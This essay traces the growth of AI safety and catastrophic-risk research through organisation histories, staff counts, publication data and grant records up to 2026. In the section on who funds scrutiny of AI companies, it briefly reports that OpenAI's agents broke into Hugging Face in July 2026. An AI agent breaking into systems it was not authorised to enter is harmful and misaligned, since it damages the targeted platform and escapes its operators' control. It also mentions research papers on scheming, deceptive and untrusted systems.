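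Karnofsky was open about the weaknesses of the case. He feared an "echo chamber" of friends and effective altruists, so his staff asked 35 other AI researchers to talk, and 25 did. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. However, a few prominent researchers they thought likely to be highly sceptical declined, and most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question. Their general approval is therefore weak evidence that Karnofsky was right, though it evidently reassured him.

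### OpenAI and the university centres

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Their stated aim was to develop AI to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Starting another laboratory to build a dangerous technology was an odd response to a year of warnings about it.

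In August 2016 Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He wanted to redirect AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge that October under Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, had promised £10 million over ten years for research on the opportunities and dangers of AI.

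In January 2017, three years after its founding, the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published a set of principles for AI development that addressed the technology's risks. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning.

### How the explanations fare

The evidence explanation fits the order of events at Open Philanthropy. The deep-learning results came first, Karnofsky cited them, and his priorities changed afterwards. It fits Bostrom less well, because his argument was much older than those results. The most famous result of the period, the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, came after Musk's gift, the founding of OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's first decision. Karnofsky mentioned it two months later but thought it debatable whether anyone should have been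 surprised. He also wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day. By 2016, people had learned that AI was improving quickly and that some distinguished researchers took the danger seriously, but nobody had yet observed the danger itself.

Large gifts do not explain how the growth began, because none preceded the Future of Life Institute, the *Huffington Post* article or the planning of Bostrom's book. The volunteers organised a conference, which attracted the money. Donors mattered a great deal from then on, and Musk and Open Philanthropy between them helped fund the 37 grants, OpenAI and the Berkeley centre. Universities also had other sources of money, including the Leverhulme Trust. The European Research Council gave Bostrom a large grant in 2015, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thank the Templeton World Charity Foundation for helping to pay for the first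 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk.

The account of a movement that recruited well fits this period best. A few people were involved at almost every stage. Daniel Dewey, for example, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, was a research associate of MIRI, helped to run the 2015 competition, and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the competition's review panel. As Frickel and Gross would predict, high-status scholars such as Hawking and Russell spoke out early, and the open letter presented safety as part of doing good AI research. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any field this small will have the same people in many roles. But these networks were in place before the large gifts, which is hard to explain if people joined because of the money.

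There is less evidence that the organisations grew out of the interests of AI companies. Pueyo reports a suspicion that Musk made his gift to pre-empt public hostility to AI, and Musk did run a company that was developing self-driving cars. Pueyo also notes that the signatories of a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons admitted that they wanted to avoid a public backlash against AI. But Musk was warning about AI more than a year before OpenAI existed, and the founding money for the university centres did not come from AI companies. Commercial motives may have encouraged some signatures, but they don't explain who started the organisations.

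Public attention rose sharply between April 2014 and January 2015, just before the first big gift, so fashion could plausibly have influenced Musk. It is a less plausible influence on Open Philanthropy, which had been talking to MIRI since 2013. Karnofsky saw press coverage as a hazard because exaggerated stories might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. The best test of the fashion explanation is whether interest later collapsed, and by 2017 it was too early to tell.

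A chronology can rule out causes that came too late, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. That requires a comparison, ideally with a risk that had the same philosophical argument and the same supporters but no sudden technical progress. Engineered pandemics come close, but AI also attracted Musk, so the comparison can't separate the effect of his involvement from that of technical progress.

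Announcement dates are also an imprecise guide to when funders made their decisions. Open Philanthropy told the institute in about May 2015 that it expected to give at least $1 million, but the public did not learn of this until July. The Leverhulme Trust must have decided to fund the centre well before it opened. When two announcements are a few months apart, the decision announced second may have been made first.

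The people involved may not be fully reliable sources. Karnofsky explained his change of mind after he had committed his organisation to the cause, and people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. Staff of the Future of Life Institute reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's reports on its grant before publication, although the reports still contain plenty of criticism, including the complaint that the institute had an incentive to present its applicants favourably while asking for money. The transcripts from 2013 and January 2014 are better evidence because nobody in them knew what would happen next.

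### Was 2014 a turning point?

For existential-risk research as a whole, 2014 looks like a convenient date. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list four institutes founded from 2011 to 2013 and only two from 2014 to 2016: the Future of Life Institute and a group at Freiburg that studies the law and governance of existential risk. Their list leaves out OpenAI and the new AI centres at Cambridge and Berkeley. When these are included, nearly all the acceleration is in AI.

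Even for AI, January 2015 is a better candidate for the turning point than any month of 2014. The conference, the open letter and Musk's gift all came within about two weeks, and they made it possible for academics to apply for money to study a subject that people were already discussing. The article and the book of 2014 probably helped bring this about. But they can't explain why some organisations were founded earlier, and the institutes on Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's list that study existential risk in general appeared no faster after 2014 than before.

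## Counts of organisations, staff and publications

Counts of organisations, staff and papers can show how large the field has become and when it grew fastest. They are hard to compile because AI companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, and many academics spend only part of their time on it. Compilers also have to decide whether to include groups that study problems such as biased hiring software.

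### Two counts of AI safety staff

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the total at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time researchers as one. About 300 did technical research, and the other 100 worked on policy, governance and similar subjects. McAleese counted only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and so excluded work on the safety of self-driving cars, for example.

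He listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many researchers each had. He relied first on the organisations' web pages, then on people who worked there, then on publications, and last on LinkedIn. To find researchers outside these organisations, he went through about six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI safety. This added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees.

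Readers quickly found mistakes. One pointed out that two organisations on the non-technical list had no full-time researchers, and thought the true non-technical total was nearer 55. McAleese removed the two and lowered several other figures, but he also added people he had missed and kept the round figure of 100.

Other estimates from the time vary widely. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that 300 people worked in the whole field, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, thought there were about 100 technical researchers, up from about 30 in 2017. Yet McAleese also cited a figure of 450 people working on AI safety in 2021, counting only the most engaged effective altruists, though presumably many of them were not doing full-time research.

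McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 and estimated about 1,100 FTEs, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. This time he used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web, to help find organisations, and then visited their websites himself. He described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

### How fast did the staff grow?

Staff increased from 400 to 1,100 in three years, which is compound growth of about 40% a year. But McAleese also fitted curves to his 2025 data, and these give much lower annual rates of 21% for technical staff, 24% for technical organisations, and about 30% for both non-technical staff and non-technical organisations.

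Part of the gap arises because the curves cover 2010 to 2025, so they average the recent boom with a slow decade before it. Most of the rest comes from two changes McAleese made between the counts.

In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its current size, but in 2025 he assumed that each had been its current size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, had about 30 technical safety staff in 2025, so he also counted about 30 for 2010, when it was founded. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 researchers then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Overstating the early numbers makes the field's growth look slower than it was.

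He also changed which organisations he counted. The 2022 count included 20 technical organisations, but 39 of those on the 2025 list already existed in 2022. Some are professors' research groups, whose members he may have counted as individuals the first time. His judgements about particular organisations changed too. After readers objected in 2022, he put the Leverhulme Centre at 4 people, and in 2025 at 25.

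If we apply the 2025 list to 2022, keeping the assumption that organisations never change size, the total for 2022 rises from 400 to about 700:

| | 2022, first count | 2022, using the 2025 list | 2025 | Yearly growth from first count | Yearly growth using the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 405 | 600 | 26% | 14% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 295 | 500 | 71% | 19% |
| Total | 400 | 700 | 1,100 | 40% | 16% |

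The 16% is probably too low, because many of these organisations were smaller in 2022 than they are now. The second count also had no category for independent researchers. But 40% is probably too high, because the first count missed so many organisations. The difference matters most for non-technical work, where an apparent fivefold increase becomes much less than a doubling.

McAleese's 2022 forecast had the same problem. He expected the number of technical organisations to double from 20 to 40 by about 2030, but his own later list shows there were already almost 40 when he made the forecast. His old model was closer on technical staff, predicting 484 in 2025, about 20% below his new count.

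Even the higher growth rate is low compared with the industry's. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or nearly 80% a year. Safety researchers may well have become a smaller share of the people working on advanced AI even as their numbers rose.

### Missing people and doubtful inclusions

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese's total covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. Many academics work on the subject outside them. The same researcher noted that the list omitted several Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had estimated.

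Another reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years. If McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working on AI safety for years, there are probably more he has yet to find. Extrapolating from past revisions, this reader suggested that the true figure for 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than the count, which would mean roughly 1,650 to 2,200 people in the field.

Other errors make the counts too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people attributed to it worked on risks from transformative AI, and that the rest studied ethics and other subjects. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are mostly known for work on the effects of existing AI systems, so the 2025 total covers a wider field than the 2022 definition did.

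McAleese found that the number of researchers who tagged their own Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. This measure is crude, since researchers can add a tag without doing any new work, but it doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion, gives a more recent estimate of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. When the companies declined to give Olson their staff numbers, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%.

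McAleese had found only about 105 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a few months earlier. The gap is weak evidence of growth, because Glass.ai used a much broader definition. It included people working on security or on stopping chatbots from worsening psychosis, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and people paid to report bugs. At Anthropic, Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff, compared with McAleese's 40. Anthropic said that even 119 was materially too low because people throughout the company worked on reducing risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies gave its own.

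Companies have an interest in making their safety staff look numerous, and Olson was arguing that they had too few. If the choice of definition can change the estimate for a single company threefold, anyone comparing counts by different people could mistake a change of definition for growth.

### Government institutes

Governments had no AI safety institutes until 2023. McAleese estimated that the UK's AI Security Institute had 75 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, with 50 in technical research and 25 in governance. He estimated 50 for the European AI Office, which he said was founded in 2024, and 10 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. These figures are an outsider's round guesses.

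Together the three have 135 staff, about 12% of the field and almost a third of the staff at organisations founded after 2022. McAleese counted more technical staff at the British institute than at any other organisation on his list, including Anthropic.

These three bodies are the best evidence in the staff counts that the concern is becoming institutionalised. Taxpayers fund them, so they depend on politicians rather than on the same few donors as many charities. Politicians can easily change an institute's name or purpose, and a headcount doesn't show whether its staff still work on catastrophic risks.

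### When the organisations were founded

McAleese's 2025 list gives a founding year for each organisation. Counting Apart Research once, since he entered it twice by mistake, the recent years look like this:

| Year | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
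| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 |

The number of new technical research organisations rose sharply in 2021. Twenty-three were founded in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and 25 in the two years after. Public excitement about ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why the boom began. Language models were already improving fast in 2020 and 2021, and donors were already paying for safety research, so either the evidence of AI progress or the available money could explain it.

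The number of new policy and advocacy groups followed a different pattern, rising from six in 2021 and 2022 to eighteen in 2023 and 2024. This is what one would expect if ChatGPT, and the alarm that followed it, created a demand for policy. We can't tell from these counts whether people were reacting to evidence or following a fashion, because ChatGPT both provided plenty of evidence and made the concern fashionable.

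In 2021 and 2022, founders added more than one new technical organisation for every two that already existed, but in 2023 and 2024 they added fewer than one for every three. Competition for money and researchers may have begun to slow the founding of new groups, which would be a form of density dependence.

It is too early to be confident that the curve is levelling off. When a reader suggested that it was, McAleese replied that 2025 wasn't over yet. New organisations are also the easiest to miss, since many have no website or publications in their first year. Organisations that closed long ago are easy to miss too, because they leave less trace. McAleese's technical list records only three closures, all in 2024, which is suspiciously few for about 70 organisations.

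### Organisations concerned with other risks

There is no comparable count of staff working on pandemics, nuclear war or the other dangers. The closest substitute is a list of institutions in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Sundaram and Mani both work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

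They list about 50 institutions but give no staff numbers. Only four are university institutes devoted mainly to existential and global catastrophic risk: the Cambridge centre, the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a graduate school at Kyoto and a centre at Peking University. They also write that Asia has no institution explicitly focused on these risks, which is hard to reconcile with the last two. Most of the others study catastrophe alongside other subjects. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security works on pandemics, for instance, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative on weapons. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a network, studies how people could eat if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked sunlight.

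Only seven of these institutions also appear on McAleese's lists. Sundaram and Mani put just three under AI, and one of those is the main professional association of AI researchers. The two attempts to list the field's organisations therefore produced almost entirely different results, depending on whether they started from AI or from catastrophe.

We can't get a growth rate from Sundaram and Mani's list either. Some of the organisations, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, began in the early years of the nuclear age. Others, such as the World Economic Forum and Chatham House, would exist without the idea of existential risk. The boom in AI safety organisations is therefore no evidence of a boom in work on other catastrophes. We have to look for that evidence in publications.

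### Publications on catastrophic risk

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that used the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Many were about unrelated subjects, such as existential risks to an industry or to a person with a serious illness.

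To remove irrelevant documents, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar if their reference lists overlap. They gave less weight to widely cited works, so that a few famous books would not make everything look alike. Software then sorted the documents into clusters, and the team discarded those that most of its members judged irrelevant. The team also set aside about half of the original documents because these shared few or no references with the rest, but checked them by hand and discussed the important ones separately.

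The review kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, a fifteenfold increase, or about 23% a year. This rate is sensitive to the small starting number. It would be 19% if there had been 15 documents in 2010, and 30% if there had been 5.

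The search finds papers by their wording, so some of this growth may reflect the spread of two fairly new terms. A climate scientist who would once have written about "dangerous warming" may now use one of these terms in the introduction and change nothing else. For an earlier bibliography, Shackelford and colleagues used machine learning and the judgements of many researchers to find relevant papers, whatever their exact wording. According to Jehn and colleagues, the papers that researchers tagged as relevant in that bibliography show the same upward trend.

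Sundaram and Mani also found a steep rise from around 2010, but far fewer papers than Jehn and colleagues, who searched the full text of documents where they could, which catches passing mentions. Up to 2024, the database Scopus had 455 results for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science had 244 and 76. Sundaram worked on both studies, so their findings about the trend are not fully independent.

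### AI's share of the literature

AI accounts for around a quarter of the documents each year, and climate change for slightly less. Governance and the foundations cluster dominated the first decade. Since 2010 the proportions have stayed fairly similar, except that governance has fallen steadily and food security appeared in 2015. The literature on other risks must therefore have grown at roughly the same pace as the literature on AI, at least until 2023. Staff counts that cover only AI cannot show this.

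However, the search misses much of the work on both sides. Technical AI safety researchers often post their results on the Alignment Forum or similar sites, which OpenAlex doesn't cover. Kirchner and colleagues collected AI safety research from many sources in 2022 and found that only a small part had appeared in conventional academic outlets. They also found that new forum posts and preprints rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, an increase of about 80% a year.

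Older fields are missing because their researchers had their own terms, journals and colleagues long before anyone spoke of existential risk, and did not need the new label. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have studied it since 1945, and asteroids and ecological collapse hardly appear. The search can also miss technical papers by people within the field. Jehn himself co-wrote a study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war that mentions neither phrase.

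The only interruption came in 2020, when the number of documents clearly fell. Science as a whole had no such dip, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that AI papers kept increasing through the pandemic. In catastrophic-risk research, output on pandemics rose while output on every other topic fell or stood still. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have switched to working on COVID-19, inside or outside universities. If so, the field responded quickly to a real disaster but had too few people to keep up its other work.

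Something similar may now be happening because of AI. When the review came out, Jehn said it felt a bit like a requiem, because so much of the funding had moved to AI that nearly every researcher he knew who worked on other risks was worried. He works on food security, so he has a stake in the matter but is also well placed to notice such a shift. His data end before most of it could show up in publications.

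### A small and concentrated field

A few people write much of the literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, have published the most, and many of the other prolific authors also work on food security. A small group produced most of the documents in the food-security and foundations clusters. Most of the leading authors work or worked at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre or the Future of Humanity Institute. Losing one or two of these institutions could noticeably reduce the output of a whole topic.

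Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. Sundaram and Mani give 64.8% for recent work, and 38.8% for the rest of Europe. The two shares total more than 100%, probably because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each. About three-quarters of the authors in the review by Jehn and colleagues are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman.

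No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* mostly publishes the general, foundational papers, and *AI & Society* publishes those about AI. Jehn and colleagues recommend starting a new journal and holding more conferences outside Britain and the United States, though they acknowledge that the field may be too small to support its own journal, or may be better served by publishing in other disciplines' journals.

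This is a weakness if the field needs secure academic posts to last, as Frickel and Gross's theory implies, because hiring committees usually want publications in journals they recognise. Jehn and colleagues nonetheless describe the field as firmly established because it produces many documents on many topics every year. That output shows the field's size and breadth, but it doesn't show whether the field would survive the loss of its main institutes.

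### Has the field outgrown science in general?

Catastrophic-risk research grew from ten documents in 2010 to 150 in 2023. The world's scientific output grows by only a few per cent a year, and at 5% a year the ten documents would have become only 19, so general expansion can't explain most of the increase. But almost any new specialism grows quickly from so small a base, and 150 documents a year is still very few.

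AI is a more demanding comparison, because AI research has expanded quickly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Accepted papers at these conferences rose from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, or about 24% a year. Catastrophic-risk research had grown at about the same rate since 2010, so by this standard it only kept pace.

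AI safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,290, a 37-fold increase. The conferences almost tripled in size, which explains a small part of that, and the rest comes from safety's larger share. A similar classification of papers at the three biggest machine-learning conferences puts safety's share at 0.3% in 2019, 1.0% in 2022 and 6.1% in 2025. In 2026, it was 8.3% at the two that had taken place by the summer.

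These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva defined it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. *Brainrot* (2026) covered an overlapping set of conferences and used a broader definition, under which hazards from information were the largest topic. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Safety's share thus rose by a third in three years under the broader definition, compared with a sixfold rise at the three machine-learning conferences under Silva's.

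Researchers who already worked on the reliability of AI may have moved to problems closer to catastrophe, or they may have kept the same problems and described them differently. Open Philanthropy worried about the second possibility in 2017, and a language model given only titles and abstracts can't distinguish it from the first. The largest topic among the safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, with 657 of 2,328 papers. Researchers may study it for many reasons unrelated to extinction. Only 34 of the papers were about systems that scheme or deceive, and only nine were about how to keep control of a system that cannot be trusted.

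The authors' affiliations are also relevant to what drove the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting percentage, and the 16% is a minimum, because the check covered a fixed list of names and could miss an acknowledgement late in a paper. Still, the organisations and donors who started the field evidently do not directly fund most of the new work. They may have trained some of its authors or persuaded conference reviewers that the subject was respectable. It is also possible that thousands of researchers would have begun studying the faults of language models without any encouragement once the models were widely available.

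## Grant records: who paid, how much and when

Grant databases usually list the donor, recipient, amount and date, so they can help show whether money arrived before or after the growth in staff. McAleese, who counted the staff, also added up the grants in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which he updated in January 2025. His totals for Open Philanthropy jump from year to year, largely because it often makes grants that cover several years. In 2021, he notes, it gave the Berkeley centre $11 million for five years. Funders also give to each other, so anyone who adds up their reports may count the same dollar twice.

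### The first ten years

Musk's $10 million in 2015 was more than the whole field spent in 2017, which the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019. The two estimates may not cover quite the same work, so the true increase could be smaller.

Open Philanthropy became the main funder. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a field that began with modest gifts from a few private donors and grew substantially after Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016. By 2023 the programme had given out $330 million. It paid for fellowships, conferences and academic research, supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and helped to start many new organisations. One grant gave $30 million to OpenAI, and some people in the movement think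 it sped up the development of dangerous AI. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

McAleese found almost the same total, $336 million, which was about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given away. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its mean was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants made up much of the total. Tallinn provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given AI safety projects about $53 million since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had given about $10 million. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million in 2022 before it collapsed.

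The largest gift of the period barely shows up in these figures. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, twice what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. But selling that much of a cryptocurrency tends to push its price down. One of McAleese's readers guessed that the institute might get $300 million for it and spend $30 million a year for ten years, but doubted that it would spend anything like that in 2024. McAleese later estimated the institute's AI safety grants for that year at $5 million.

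### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of its grants in those two areas, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The total for 2026 was on track to pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

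It gives two main reasons for the urgency. Its staff think AI powerful enough to transform the world could arrive within a few years, judging by the systems' progress and the companies' revenue. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to hire and plan now so that they can use the new money well. Only the first reason is about evidence of danger, since the second would apply even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

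Coefficient Giving has also simplified approval, so a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, an exception to Jehn's complaint that money had moved from other risks to AI.

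The $1 billion consists of promises, some of which cover several years, so payments in 2026 will be lower. This may be why the published figures don't quite add up. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributes roughly half of that to global health charities. Adding $1 billion for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity would bring the total above $2 billion, before any grants for farm animals, another of its main causes.

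The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants and donors from the summer of 2026, covers the other funders as well. Many of its figures are guesses from public information:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Its own forecast agrees |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | The first half of the year, doubled |
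| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | $130M of grants announced by the summer |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Its own plans |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of its planned range of $20–40M |
| Smaller funders | about $30M | about $50M | Mostly estimates |
| Total | about $555M | about $1.8B | |

Coefficient Giving's August commitments make its row in the table credible. Longview, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, is harder to predict. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, but a few donors could easily make the second-half increase much larger or smaller.

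The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the least certain funder. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that it promised in March to give away $1 billion over the following year. Besides AI safety, the pledge also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children. The foundation gave $7.6 million to all causes in 2024.

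Some rows overlap. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the first donors to a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The known overlaps involve small funders, so they probably change the total by only a few per cent. The table also leaves out government institutes and AI companies' in-house safety teams.

### How much depends on one funder

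Published figures don't allow a separate share for every year, but they do cover most of the period:

| Period | Largest funder | Total counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, the Future of Life Institute's competition only | Musk, $6M | $7.2M | 83% |
| All grants to about 2023, four main funds | Open Philanthropy, $336M | $431M | 78% |
| 2023, three main funds | Open Philanthropy, $46M | $80M | 57% |
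| 2024, McAleese's count | Open Philanthropy, $63.6M | $111.2M | 57% |
| 2024, using Coefficient Giving's own figure | Open Philanthropy, $168M | $216M | 78% |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, $400M | $555M | 72% |
| 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving, $1B | $1.8B | 56% |

The two figures for 2024 are far apart. McAleese used a public database in January 2025, when some of the year's grants may not have been in it, and counted only work on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving could count all its own grants, and it included security and field-building. But combining its figure with McAleese's list of other funders overstates its share, because the list omits Longview. Longview directed less than $30 million that year, and adding the full $30 million would lower the share to 68%. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, therefore probably supplied around 70% of the money in both 2024 and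 2025.

One test of whether the concern will last is whether the field could lose its largest donor and still cover more than half its costs. The field would have clearly failed this test in 2025 and would narrowly fail it in 2026, when the remaining donors would cover 44%. That is about $780 million, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025, so the field as a whole could survive the loss, though organisations that had just doubled their staff because of a single large grant might not.

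Relying on one funder also limits what people can work on. If a few grantmakers misjudge a line of research, it can be left without money. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through a private foundation, which under American law can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Groups that want to lobby for strict laws therefore have to look elsewhere for funding.

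Some organisations have spread the risk by raising money from several funders. The research group FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The list doesn't show how much each gave, so most of the money may still come from one of them.

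### Fortunes from AI companies

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon give far more than all these funders combined. The company went public in autumn 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders spent 1% of their pledge on AI safety in a year, that would be about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

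Estimates of the total are larger still. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If they spent 10% of this a year, they would give $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared a similar figure to four or five Gates Foundations. But American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate the annual total would be about $18.5 billion.

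The founders' public pledges do not appear to be legally binding. They promised a share of their equity, so the amount depends on the share price. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can also put money into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

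Much of the money will also go to other causes. Anthropic's donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing to ask them for money. OpenAI's non-profit is a reason to be cautious about promises in general. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to managing the effects of AI, without saying when it would spend the money. The non-profit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI set up its for-profit business.

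Even donors who keep their promises may have trouble spending the money well. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which follow the same political strategy. New donors could give large sums to these groups and provoke a backlash, or they could hold back. He would prefer them to first build up groups with a wider range of views.

### Who pays for scrutiny of AI companies

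In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and has since been promised more than $70 million over two years. That money came mostly from a fortune made from Facebook. TNW points out that the next large sums may come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine.

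An Anthropic founder who still owns shares would lose money if an investigation damaged the company, and might gain if one damaged OpenAI. Even if the donor never interferes, a researcher who wants a grant renewed may choose a gentler question, and a donor who made a fortune building AI may sincerely prefer technical research to campaigns for a halt. Selling the shares before making grants would remove the direct financial interest, but not the donor's loyalty to former colleagues. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But it has some investments in the industry, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive some of the resulting equity.

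So far, AI companies have given outside researchers fairly little. In McAleese's count for 2024, OpenAI's grant programme and a fund backed by an industry forum provided $12.9 million, or 12% of the total. He also estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams. To get this figure, he multiplied the number of researchers by an average wage and doubled the result to cover other costs. Wealth from AI shares could give people with a stake in the industry much more influence over the field than these corporate budgets do.

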